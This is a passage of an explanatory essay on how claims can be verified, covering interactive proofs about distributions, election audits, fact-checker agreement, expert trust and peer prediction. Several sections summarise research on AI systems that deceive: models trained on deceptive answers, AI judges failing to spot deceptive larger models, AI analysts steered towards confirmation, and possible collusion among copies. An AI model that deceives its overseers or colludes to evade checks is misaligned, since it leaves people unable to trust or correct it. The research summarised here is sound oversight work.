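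Canonne and colleagues have in mind companies that sell data. Before the sale, a buyer wants to know that a dataset contains an interesting pattern, but the seller does not want to reveal the data. When the seller is honest, the buyer learns almost nothing from the seller's correct answers, because the buyer already knows how each coin landed. The same approach works for other claims that something is *not* so, for example that two characteristics of a population are not independent.

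The newspaper must keep its coin tosses secret. Chiesa and Gur show that if it had to reveal them as it went, a conversation of any length would face the same kind of limit as a single message: the amount of communication times the number of samples could not fall much below what an unaided verifier needs. Using secret coins can conflict with privacy, though, because the newspaper sends the agency some of the cases it has drawn. This does no harm when the agency already has them on file, but a hospital that uses its own patients to check an outsider's claim might object to sharing their records. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the verifier's sample must stay private in a strict sense, secret coins bring no real advantage in one-round protocols.

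### Why an even spread still takes about 1,000 samples

The opposite claim, that the cases are spread evenly, is much harder to verify. If the newspaper works alone, its main clue is how often it draws the same block twice. In 100 draws there are 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a one in a million chance of matching if the spread is even, or two in a million if all the cases fall in some unknown half of the blocks. The newspaper will almost certainly see 100 different blocks in both situations and learn nothing. With 5,000 draws there are about 12.5 million pairs, so it can expect 12 or 13 matches if the spread is even and 25 if the cases fall in half of the blocks, which is usually enough of a difference to tell the two apart. Matches start to appear at around √k draws, which is where the figure of 1,000 comes from.

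Chiesa and Gur give a short argument that the agency cannot help the newspaper manage with fewer samples. Suppose a conversation with the agency let the newspaper verify an even spread with only 100 samples. The only perfectly even spread has a millionth of the cases in every block, so the newspaper can work out what an honest agency would say at each step if the claim were true. It can therefore write both sides of the conversation itself and apply the test to its 100 samples without the agency.

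If the spread is even, the imaginary agency gives the same answers as a real, honest agency would, and the newspaper accepts with a probability of at least 2/3. If the spread is far from even, the imaginary answers are misleading, but a dishonest agency could have given the same ones. A sound test has to withstand such answers, so the newspaper rejects with a probability of at least 2/3. The newspaper would then have a working test that uses 100 samples and no prover. But every test without a prover needs about 1,000 samples, so the supposed conversation cannot exist.

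The length of the conversation makes no difference, nor does whether the newspaper keeps secrets. Canonne and colleagues add that several provers who know the same distribution would not help either. The argument fails for uneven spreads because there are a great many of them. An honest agency's guesses depend on which blocks have too many cases, and the newspaper cannot imitate those guesses because it does not know which blocks those are.

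The contrast resembles the one between NP and coNP, except that the limit of about √k samples is a theorem, while most theorists only expect that NP and coNP differ. The limit holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

### Entropy and the number of categories

Most people who ask about a distribution want to know a quantity, such as how many categories occur (the *support size*) or how evenly the population is divided among them. *Entropy*, a common measure of evenness, is about 19.9 bits if the cases fall evenly in a million blocks and 18.9 bits if they fall evenly in half a million. Estimating either quantity, or the distance from an even spread, takes about k/log k samples without a prover's help. Herman and Rothblum (2022) found in *Verifying The Unseen* that a prover can reduce this to about √k samples for all three with just two messages.

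In this protocol, the verifier again mixes real cases with blocks picked at random and sends the mixture to the prover. If the verifier does not reject, it gets a rough histogram of the distribution, which shows how much of the population falls in very common categories, how much in slightly less common ones, and so on. The histogram is enough to check any property that does not depend on the categories' labels. If the claimed entropy is off by more than a chosen margin, the verifier very probably rejects. The guarantee for support size also assumes that every category that occurs contains at least 1/k of the population, because no moderate sample would reveal a category with one member in a billion.

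The first version of the protocol required too much computation from an honest prover to be practical for a large population. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) gives a version in which the prover's work grows only slightly faster than k. The verifier cannot use far fewer than √k samples. An even spread over all the blocks and an even spread over half of them differ by one bit of entropy and by a factor of two in support size, so a protocol that verified either quantity with far fewer samples could distinguish the two cases, which would contradict the theorem about even spreads.

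The number of samples may be well above 1,000, since √k leaves out powers of log k and the number grows quickly as the margin shrinks. Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, let the verifier ask for a random member of a few chosen categories, such as a random case from either of two named blocks. This reduces the number of samples, which then depends on a power of log k instead of √k. A newspaper could do this if it could search the register by block, but not if it could only stop people in the street.

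### Predictors and percentages

Many claims based on data are rules for making predictions, such as which applicants will repay a loan. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) ask whether a verifier can check that a rule is nearly as good as any other of its kind with less data than it takes to find one. A small sample is enough to estimate how often the rule is wrong, but whether an error rate of 15% is good depends on how well the best rule does. The verifier therefore needs evidence from a prover that every rule makes many errors. Suppose each rule approves everyone whose income is above some cut-off. The prover points to two groups, people with incomes below $30,000 who repaid their loans and people with incomes above $40,000 who did not, each making up 10% of applicants. Any cut-off that is right about even one person in the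 first group is wrong about everyone in the second, so every rule is wrong about at least 10% of applicants, and the verifier needs only a small sample to confirm the size of the groups. For rules made of d such cut-offs, finding a good one takes about d samples and checking one takes about √d. For another class of rules, however, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that checking takes about as many samples as learning. That result also depends on the prover having limited resources. Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* that a constant number of labelled examples is always enough if the honest prover may use unlimited resources.

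A verifier can check a claim about a single percentage without a prover, but a prover can still save labour. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, separate the work of collecting an item from the work of judging it. Suppose a company claims that its AI model answers 90% of patients' questions correctly, and a regulator's doctor needs ten minutes to mark each answer. To estimate the true figure within one percentage point, with a 5% chance of error, the regulator needs 18,445 questions, which would take the doctor more than 3,000 hours to mark.

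Instead, the regulator can collect the questions and have the company mark the answers. If the true figure is more than two percentage points from the claim, and the sample is accurate to within one point, the company can match its claim only by marking at least 1% of the answers wrongly. The regulator's doctor then re-marks 299 answers chosen at random, which takes 50 hours and has a 95% chance of finding at least one false mark. The number of answers the doctor has to mark grows in proportion to 1/g, where g is the margin of error, when it would otherwise grow in proportion to 1/g².

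The regulator still has to collect all 18,445 questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that interacting with a prover cannot avoid the 1/g² growth in fresh samples, unless the percentage is close to 0 or 100. The simple check above would also fail an honest company if the two sides' markers honestly disagreed. The paper's protocol tolerates such disagreement as long as the gap between the claims it must accept and those it must reject is more than twice the average disagreement. If the doctors disagree about 3% of the answers, the regulator cannot use the protocol to detect an exaggeration of less than about six percentage points.

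### Election audits

Officials already use a test of this kind to check who won an election. The statistician Philip Stark introduced the *risk-limiting audit* in 2008, and Colorado began using it statewide in 2017. Voters mark paper ballots, machines count them, and officials announce a winner. Auditors then try to determine whether a full hand count of the paper would give the same winner, without having to do one.

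Election officials first publish the totals and a list of how many ballots are in each box. Then somebody rolls dice in public, and a published program uses the result to select ballots at random. Auditors read those ballots and keep drawing more until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand and that count decides the election, so a correct result always survives. The *risk limit*, α, is the largest possible chance that the audit lets a wrong result stand, whether the cause was a hacker, a software bug or a badly adjusted scanner.

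BRAVO, a widely used test, keeps a running score. Suppose the announced result is 60% to 40% and the risk limit is 5%. The score starts at 1. The auditors multiply it by 1.2 for each sampled ballot for the announced winner and by 0.8 for each ballot for the loser, and they stop when it reaches 20. If the election was a tie, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the announced winner lost, the chance is smaller still. If the announced result is right, the logarithm of the score rises by about 0.02 per ballot on average. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3, so the audit takes about 150 ballots.

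For a margin m, which is the difference between the two candidates' shares of the vote, the logarithm rises by about m²/2 per ballot. The expected sample size is therefore

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m².

The square makes close elections expensive. With a margin of one point, the audit takes about 60,000 ballots.

A different kind of audit uses the machines' own records. Many scanners keep a file that shows how they read each ballot, and auditors can match each entry to a piece of paper. Anyone can add up the file and confirm that it gives the announced totals. If the announced winner really lost, the errors in the file must add up to at least the whole margin. One misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, when the scanner gives a vote for one candidate to the other, so at least a share m/2 of the entries must be wrong. The chance that n random ballots all match their entries is then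 at most (1 − m/2)^n. Setting this equal to α gives

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m.

The table gives the sample sizes for a risk limit of 5%. The last column assumes the auditors find no errors, so in practice they draw somewhat more ballots to allow for a few.

| Result | Margin | Reading ballots only | Comparing ballots with the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 20 points | 150 | 29 |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | 1 point | 60,000 | 598 |
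| Georgia, presidential election of 2020 | 0.24 points | 1 million | 2,500 |

None of these figures depends on how many people voted. The file is a certificate, and it saves more work than the company's marks saved the regulator, because it reduces both the number of ballots auditors have to draw and the number they have to read. The file has an entry for every ballot in a fixed pile, so its total is exact and the auditors have no sampling error to allow for. The regulator had no equivalent total, because nobody has a complete list of the questions patients might ask the model.

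Joe Biden's margin in Georgia in 2020 was about 12,000 votes out of 5 million, and the state chose to count every ballot by hand. The count confirmed that he had won and revealed several thousand ballots that some counties had left out of their totals.

### Samples, categories and causes

As the missing ballots illustrate, all of these results assume that the verifier's samples come from the right population and that the prover did not choose them. Election officials work hard to meet these conditions, using sealed boxes, lists of contents and dice. The newspaper has less protection because it draws its cases from a register that the agency keeps. If the agency has left out the cases from one region, every calculation above will still work but will describe the wrong population. Canonne and colleagues suggest that a seller of data can commit to a dataset before the buyer chooses which records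 to see. That stops the seller from changing the records afterwards, but it does not show that they were accurate.

Surveys have a similar problem even if nobody is dishonest. If only one person in ten answers the phone, the formulas apply only to the people who answer, and a larger sample just makes the estimate for that group more precise. Couteau and colleagues acknowledge that real data collection rarely produces truly independent samples. When software generates the test items, the two sides can at least agree to take its random input from something neither controls, such as a lottery draw, but then they are testing the model on artificial questions.

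The parties also have to agree on the categories. Auditors need rules for what counts as a vote when a voter circles a name instead of filling in the oval. The newspaper and the agency need to agree on what counts as a case, and on the map. Cases could be spread evenly over a hundred regions and still fall in only half of the blocks within each, so there could be sound proofs both that the illness is clustered and that it is not. More samples will not settle the dispute if the two sides cannot agree on which map to use.

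Finally, the claim has to be about the population the samples come from. Suppose the agency shows, with samples that everyone trusts, that most cases occur near a certain factory. The factory may be making people ill, or people who were already ill may have moved there because the rents are low. The register could look the same either way, so no number of samples from it would show which explanation is right. Blaming the factory requires further assumptions about why people live where they do, and the factory's owners can dispute those.

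## What if there is no test that everyone accepts?

The council and its planner accepted the same table of travel times, and election auditors have rules for reading a badly marked ballot. But in many public disputes, the two sides have not agreed on what would count as passing a test. Sometimes nobody can write a test down, and sometimes people have several tests that give different verdicts. In other cases a good test exists, but only experts can run it, so everyone else has to decide which experts to believe.

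### When nobody can write the test down

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. He thinks Christiano expects them to be, while he expects the opposite. Some commenters replied that this misdescribes Christiano. As evidence for his own view, Wentworth says that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would expect to find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

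A commenter asked Wentworth whether he expected advanced AI to solve problems outside NP. Wentworth replied that most real-world problems are outside NP, and his main example was choosing a refrigerator. To put "this refrigerator is the best one for me, by my own long-term values" in NP, a buyer would have to write down a Boolean circuit (a fixed network of logical operations) that some certificate satisfies if and only if the claim is true. Wentworth has no idea how to write one. Even a perfect simulation of him inside the circuit would not help, because his long-term values differ from both what he says he wants and what he chooses. If an AI system gave him a formal proof that one refrigerator was best, he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were correct.

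One commenter answered that this confuses two meanings of "problem". In complexity theory, a problem is an exactly specified computational task. Counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula is probably outside NP, but trying every assignment and keeping count would eventually work. Nobody can describe even a slow procedure for finding the best refrigerator, so that question does not belong to any complexity class. If the buyer could write a function that quickly scored each model, the problem would be in P, since a computer could score every refrigerator on the market and pick the one with the highest score.

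This reply is right about complexity classes, but Wentworth's practical point still holds because the buyer has no verifier. It also means that people cannot use P versus NP to show that such claims are easy to check, or the harder classes to show that they are hard to check. The difficulty is in writing the test, even if a computer might run the finished test in a second.

Wentworth's other examples are hard to verify for different reasons. One is a biology paper reporting that a protein called FoxO mediates inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for clumsy fraud, but the paper does not contain enough information to show whether the result is basically correct. Biologists know roughly how to test the result, by repeating the experiment, but that is expensive, and reading the paper is a poor substitute. Another is code from a contractor. The customer could state the requirements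 in a formal language and have software check the code against them, but writing the requirements might take as much work as writing the code.

He also imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each worker succeeds 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time. When it fails, the chance that any particular worker made a mistake rises from 1% to just 1.6%, so everyone can see the failure but learns almost nothing about any one worker's part. An investigation could find the fault, but that would be a large project in itself. Voters have the same difficulty when they try to judge one measure in a large economic programme by how the economy did.

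Several commenters objected that delegation works well in everyday life, since people can tell that a water bottle doesn't leak or that a pepper grinder works without knowing how to make either. One added that verification only has to be *easier* than generation, not easy, for the slogan to be true. On that view, a refrigerator's hidden flaws count against the slogan only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

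Wentworth replied with the example of a sore neck. A chair passes every obvious test, but it holds the sitter at a slightly wrong angle to the screen, and the pain comes hours later with no clear cause. He argued that buyers can safely outsource the properties they know how to check, but that these rarely include everything that matters. For an AI system, he thinks delegation would fail if people's survival depended on even one property they could not verify. One candidate is whether the system is strategically deceiving them.

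Everyday delegation shows that people can benefit from a product without a complete test of it. A buyer checks a few properties and relies for the rest on warranties, reviews and the chance to shop elsewhere next time. But this experience provides little evidence about flaws nobody notices, because they are never recorded. Wentworth's house example is also weak evidence, since he reports only what he would expect to find there and concedes that a proper investigation would be costly.

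A buyer can also settle for a narrower claim, such as that a refrigerator costs less than $60 a year to run and makes less noise than a quiet conversation. Anyone with a meter can check that, but the narrower claim may leave out what matters most, as with the mayor's bus lanes.

### When several tests disagree

Fact-checking organisations publish verdicts on public claims, so researchers can measure how often they agree. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had a rating from both. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "Half True" or "Mostly False". An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave their agreement as a Cohen's kappa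 of 0.52. Kappa is 0 if two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If the two would agree on 30% of statements by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agreed on about 66%.

A larger comparison, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), was more encouraging. It used software to match claims that Snopes and PolitiFact checked between 2016 and 2022. Of 749 Snopes claims with a match, 521 had the same rating at both sites. The researchers read the other 228 and found only one real contradiction. In 98 cases the sites used different rating scales, in 57 the claims were not the same, and in 13 Snopes had called a claim unproven that PolitiFact called false. The contradiction concerned a column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean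 immigrants, and PolitiFact took it to mean any American.

The remaining 59 cases came from differences in focus. For example, both sites found that the salaries of members of Congress had not changed since 2009. Snopes therefore rated a claim that they had voted themselves a 21% pay raise "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because their office budgets had grown. Lee and colleagues do not count this as a conflict, and the two sites did agree on the facts. But much political argument is about whether a claim is close enough to the facts to be fair. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check, and most of the ones in this study turned out to be false or mostly false. They would probably agree less often on a random sample of politicians' claims.

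Fact-checkers mostly deal with statements about particular events. Claims about cause and effect leave more choice in how to test them. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams of social scientists the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams reported 1,253 estimates. A little over half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter showed reduced support, and 17% showed increased support.

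The teams reached 89 conclusions in all, because some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it. No two teams made the same major decisions or got the same set of numbers. The organisers recorded 107 common decisions, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use, but these decisions, together with the teams' expertise and prior beliefs, explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. Teams also interpreted similar numbers differently. The share of a team's own estimates that supported its conclusion accounted for only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

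Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thinks this looks worse than it is. The teams were really testing several hypotheses, because they could combine different measures of immigration with six questions about jobs, pensions, health care and other policies. Most estimates were close to zero, which agrees with the published study the teams started from. Much of the variation was also between estimates by the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variation and still led to widely different conclusions, which are what most readers take from a study. Both points can be true. A more exact hypothesis might have brought the teams' results closer together, but claims in public debate are seldom more exact than the one the teams received.

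Researchers did not even agree on whether politics explained the differences. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same estimates and found that pro-immigration teams tended to report more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap to five choices in research design. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reanalysed the data and traced the result to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 estimates by four teams. When they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

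A cautious public might respond to all this by believing a claim only if it passes every reasonable test. Suppose there are five tests, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, and the errors are independent. A true claim passes all five with a probability of 0.9^5, or 59%, so the combined test rejects 41% of true claims even though each test is fairly good. If each test also wrongly accepts 10% of false claims, three possible rules perform as follows:

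| A claim must pass | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All five tests | 59% | 0.001% |
| At least three tests | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| At least one test | 99.999% | 41% |

Requiring a claim to pass every test improves soundness but greatly reduces completeness. This happens when five interest groups each have a veto and each trusts a different economist. A majority rule accepts more true claims and fewer false ones than any single test would, but only because the tests' errors are independent. If all five tests relied on the same faulty survey, they would fail together and be no better than a single test.

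Real analyses fall somewhere in between. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) describes a project that took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the original data to at least five independent analysts per claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion. Every analyst supported the original claim in only 34 cases, but a majority did in 80. If every reanalysis had had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing, about 22 claims would have passed unanimously and 88 by majority. The real figures are closer together because reanalyses agreed with some claims much more often than with others. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. These results don't show which claims were true,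 so nobody can say how many of the other 66 a unanimity rule would wrongly reject.

The rule in the last row of the table, that a claim must pass at least one test, is the dangerous one if the prover can choose the test. Suppose a claim is false but one defensible analysis in ten supports it. Someone who runs 22 independent analyses has a 90% chance of finding at least one that supports the claim, and can then publish only that one. Running that many analyses used to take months. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI systems run 4,946 complete analyses of three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and quantity to estimate. They told some of the AI analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to look for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical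 and the most eager analysts, depending on the dataset.

A separate AI auditor screened out a third of the analyses, including more than half of those by analysts told to seek confirmation. The analysts' instructions still shifted the results among the analyses that passed. A sound test has to withstand whatever the prover does, so a reader who sees one respectable analysis from an interested party should ask how many others that party ran. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the full range of results along with the instructions given to the AI analysts. A verifier could also name the method before anyone sees the data, just as election officials don't let a candidate choose which ballots to audit.

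### When only experts can run the test

Suppose a town wants to know whether its old dam would survive a severe flood. Engineers have a respectable way of finding out, but it takes years to learn, and two engineers who have both done the calculations disagree. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a novice can use in this kind of situation: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

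The townspeople cannot judge the engineers' premises, but they can notice if one engineer keeps failing to answer the other's objections. That is some evidence, although it may only show who is the better debater. They can also find out who employs each engineer and where each trained. But to rely on credentials, they would have to judge whether the people who awarded them were competent.

Counting the experts who agree can overstate the evidence, because some may be repeating others. Suppose each engineer is right 80% of the time and the town initially considers the dam equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If five engineers work independently and all call the dam safe, the chance that it is safe is 99.9%. If four of them repeat what the first one says, it is still only 80%. Goldman argues that another expert's agreement with the first adds evidence only if that expert would have been less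 likely to agree had the claim been false, so followers who believe whatever a guru says add nothing to the guru's own testimony.

Track records come closest to a test that outsiders can run. Most people cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but they can see whether the prediction was right. After enough successes, they have good reason to trust the astronomer on questions they cannot check. An engineer might earn trust in the same way by predicting how much water leaks through the dam each month. But that record may not justify trusting the engineer's predictions about the severe flood, because accuracy in ordinary weather need not carry over to conditions that nobody in the town has seen.

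Some fields may not offer outsiders even this much. In *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if it takes expertise to recognise an expert in it. Outsiders have no test of their own, and the field isn't connected to another where they have one. Ethics and art criticism are plausible examples. Nguyen argues that novices can sometimes find good advice on a cognitive island, because they have some judgment of their own to start from. But if that judgment is poor, they may choose poor experts, whose teaching then makes it worse. He calls this a *runaway echo chamber*.

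A novice who judges experts by their own beliefs can pick the wrong one if those beliefs are often mistaken. Suppose a novice has to choose between a good expert, who is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a bad one, who is right about 30%. The novice picks whichever expert agrees more often with the novice's own answers. If the novice is right 60% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent, the good expert agrees with 58% of the novice's answers and the bad one with 46%. If the novice is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 42% and 54%, so the same method picks the bad expert, and the two cases look alike to the novice.

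Many policy questions are partly a matter of ordinary expertise and partly something like a cognitive island. Anyone can eventually see whether an economist's forecast of unemployment came true, but no later event will settle whether the economist was right that lower unemployment was worth higher inflation.

### Paying for honest reports

If nobody can check what experts say, one can at least try to give them a reason to be honest. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how well their reports predict the reports of others.

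Suppose a city sends two inspectors separately to every restaurant and cannot afford to check their work. Everyone knows that 90% of restaurants are clean and that each inspector judges correctly 80% of the time. A simple bonus for agreeing would encourage the inspectors to lie. When one inspector judges a kitchen dirty, there is a 62% chance that the other judged it clean, because most restaurants are clean and inspectors make mistakes, so the first inspector would do better to report "clean".

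Peer prediction pays more for agreement that is surprising. One version uses the score

100 × log₂ [P(other's report, given this report) / P(other's report)].

If both inspectors are honest, the probabilities above give these payments, in points:

| This inspector's report | The other reports "clean" | The other reports "dirty" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | +8 | −27 |
| "Dirty" | −27 | +56 |

An inspector who finds dirt can expect to earn 5.4 points by reporting it and to lose 5.1 by reporting "clean". An inspector who finds a clean kitchen also does better by saying so. Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither inspector can gain by lying as long as the other is honest, even if nobody goes back to the restaurant to check.

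However, the payments depend only on how the two reports relate to each other, and reports can match without being honest. If both inspectors stay at home and write "dirty" every time, each earns 56 points per restaurant, compared with an average of about 2 when both are honest. Neither can earn more by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for economic theory, notes that participants can earn at least as much in such uninformative equilibria as in the honest one.

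Later methods avoid this failure. If the city estimates the probabilities from the reports over many restaurants, inspectors who always write the same thing earn nothing, because their reports are no longer surprising. But the inspectors could still agree to copy each restaurant's online rating. Their reports would then always match, and if half of the ratings are good, each inspector would earn 100 points per restaurant without looking at a kitchen. They could also swap the words "clean" and "dirty" throughout. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies a related score to AI systems and proves that honesty earns the most, but the proof allows a tie with any such consistent relabelling.

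Both inspectors can be honest and still be wrong. If restaurants scrub their kitchens when they hear an inspection is due, both inspectors will report "clean" in good faith and receive their payments. Peer prediction can reward people for saying what they believe, but it cannot detect a mistake they share, so the payments don't prove that the kitchen is clean.

The guarantee of honesty can also fail. Real inspectors see degrees of dirt and have to decide how much counts as dirty. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) found that when people know more than the form lets them report, most equilibria of several well-known methods disappear, and they designed a more robust method. People can also cheat as a group. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) calculates how large a group can be before its members gain by coordinating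 their lies and honest reporting stops being an equilibrium.

Researchers have begun to use peer prediction on AI systems because it does not require a judge who knows the answer. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen's *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a small language model estimates how likely one AI system's answer is, then estimates it again after seeing a second system's answer. The second system's reward depends on how much its answer improves the prediction. The idea is that someone who understands a question can often help predict other people's answers, including their mistakes, while a misleading answer helps less.

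The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a small model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In another experiment, AI judges did worse than random guessing at recognising deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

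These results are encouraging for questions with definite answers, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy. In the training experiment, only one of the four models supplying answers had instructions to deceive, so what most answers had in common was probably the truth, or an honest attempt at it. If several AI systems had learned the same mistaken view of a policy from the same books and websites, that view would help predict their answers, and the method would reward it. The theorems also leave out collusion, which would be a serious gap if the systems were copies of one model.

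The basic theorem also assumes that everyone shares the same prior beliefs about how answers relate to one another, just as the inspectors' payments depended on everyone accepting the 90% and 80% figures. Qiu and colleagues prove that approximate honesty still holds under some disagreement about these beliefs if there are many participants and many predictors, all drawn at random from the same population. In a policy dispute, two hostile camps could each draw a large pool from their own supporters, so they would first have to agree on who belongs in the population.

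## What if the test depends on a disputed model of the world?

The factory's owners and the residents nearby can accept every entry in the health agency's register and still disagree about whether the factory made people ill, because the owners attribute the cluster of illness to low rents. Each side has a *world model*, a set of assumptions about how the world works that it uses to draw conclusions from evidence.

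### A verifier with a third input

When a test depends on a world model M, the verifier V takes M as input along with the claim x and the certificate c, which we can write as V(x, c, M). Completeness and soundness hold only if the assumptions in M are correct, so acceptance establishes that x is true if M is. Someone who rejects M can agree that the test ran properly and still learn nothing about x.

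Suppose a planner claims that a $50 million flood barrier is worth its cost, and offers a spreadsheet as the certificate. A severe flood would do $200 million of damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the barrier saves an average of $2 million a year. The spreadsheet also uses a discount rate, which is how much less a dollar counts for each year people have to wait for it. At a rate of 3%, saving $2 million a year forever is worth $67 million today, so the verifier accepts the claim. At 5% it is worth only $40 million, so the verifier rejects the claim, even though the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

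A planner who may choose M can choose the verdict, much as an interested party can run many analyses and publish the one that suits it. To prevent this, the council could fix the discount rate before it sees the spreadsheet. It could also ask for a claim that leaves the disputed part open, such as "the barrier is worth its cost at any discount rate below 4%". Supporters and opponents can both verify that claim and see exactly where they differ. But the council still needs a rate to decide whether to build.

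### Numbers, structures and starting points

People who disagree about the discount rate disagree about a number in the model M. They can often narrow such a dispute by measuring, as they could with the frequency of floods, or at least work out how much the number would have to change to alter the verdict.

The factory's owners and its neighbours disagree about the structure of M, meaning what affects what. More cases from the register would not help them, but a different kind of evidence might, such as the date each patient moved in.

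People can also agree on all of this and start from different *prior probabilities*, which are how likely they thought a claim was before they saw the evidence. Bayes' rule describes what happens next:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a study finds that illness rose soon after the factory opened, and everyone agrees that this is ten times as likely if the factory is to blame as if it is not. Before the study, a resident put the probability that the factory was to blame at 50%. A visiting doctor, who had seen many such clusters turn out to be false alarms, put it at 2%. The table shows their probabilities after that study and after two more of the same strength, with all three independent of one another.

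| | Resident | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Before any study | 50% | 2% |
| After one study | 91% | 17% |
| After two | 99% | 67% |
| After three | 99.9% | 95% |

After one study, the resident believes the factory is to blame and the doctor does not, although both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. The gap between their estimates has grown from 48 percentage points to 74. More studies would close it if someone can carry them out and both sides keep agreeing on what the results mean.

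Real disputes mix these kinds and add others. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about the risks of AI, sorts the premises of those arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral. A disputed discount rate may be partly a moral premise, since it affects how much weight the council gives to people who will live in the city a century from now.

### Questions that no affordable experiment can answer

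For some claims, more data cannot replace the model. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called a question of fact *trans-scientific* if scientists can state it in their own terms but science cannot answer it. His main example was whether a small dose of radiation causes mutations in mice.

Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, about a two-hundredth as much, raises the rate by 0.5%. Whether the effect is proportional mattered because regulators had accepted a yearly dose of about that size for people. Weinberg calculated that detecting such a rise directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, and 195 million even at 60% confidence.

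The number is so large because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, which is also why auditing a close election requires checking so many ballots. At a dose about 30 times higher, Weinberg's figure falls to about 10 million mice, roughly 8 billion divided by 30 squared.

Regulators therefore have to extrapolate from high doses, which requires assuming a curve. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the small dose adds 0.5% to the mutation rate. If it is proportional to the square of the dose, the small dose adds 0.0025%, 200 times less. Both curves fit the result at 30 roentgens perfectly. Weinberg mentions indirect experiments that favoured the second curve for X-rays, but considers them suggestive rather than definitive because they also extrapolate from higher doses. By the inverse-square rule, a direct test for the smaller effect would take 320 trillion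 mice.

His other example is a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers draw a tree of the ways components could fail, look up how reliable each component is and calculate a probability of perhaps one in 10 million per reactor per year. Even if someone ran 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to check this directly, they should expect only one accident and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. A verifier can check the reliability figures and the multiplication but cannot check that the tree includes every way of failing, and a single missing branch would make that claim false.

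Claims about single events raise a similar difficulty. Weinberg notes that during the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to estimate what Khrushchev would do, but could not do so by sampling because there was only one Khrushchev. Anyone who claims that a national law reduced unemployment has to compare the country with how it would have been without the law. A government can sometimes avoid this problem by trying a policy in randomly chosen towns. If it can make a decision only once, part of the comparison has to come from a model.

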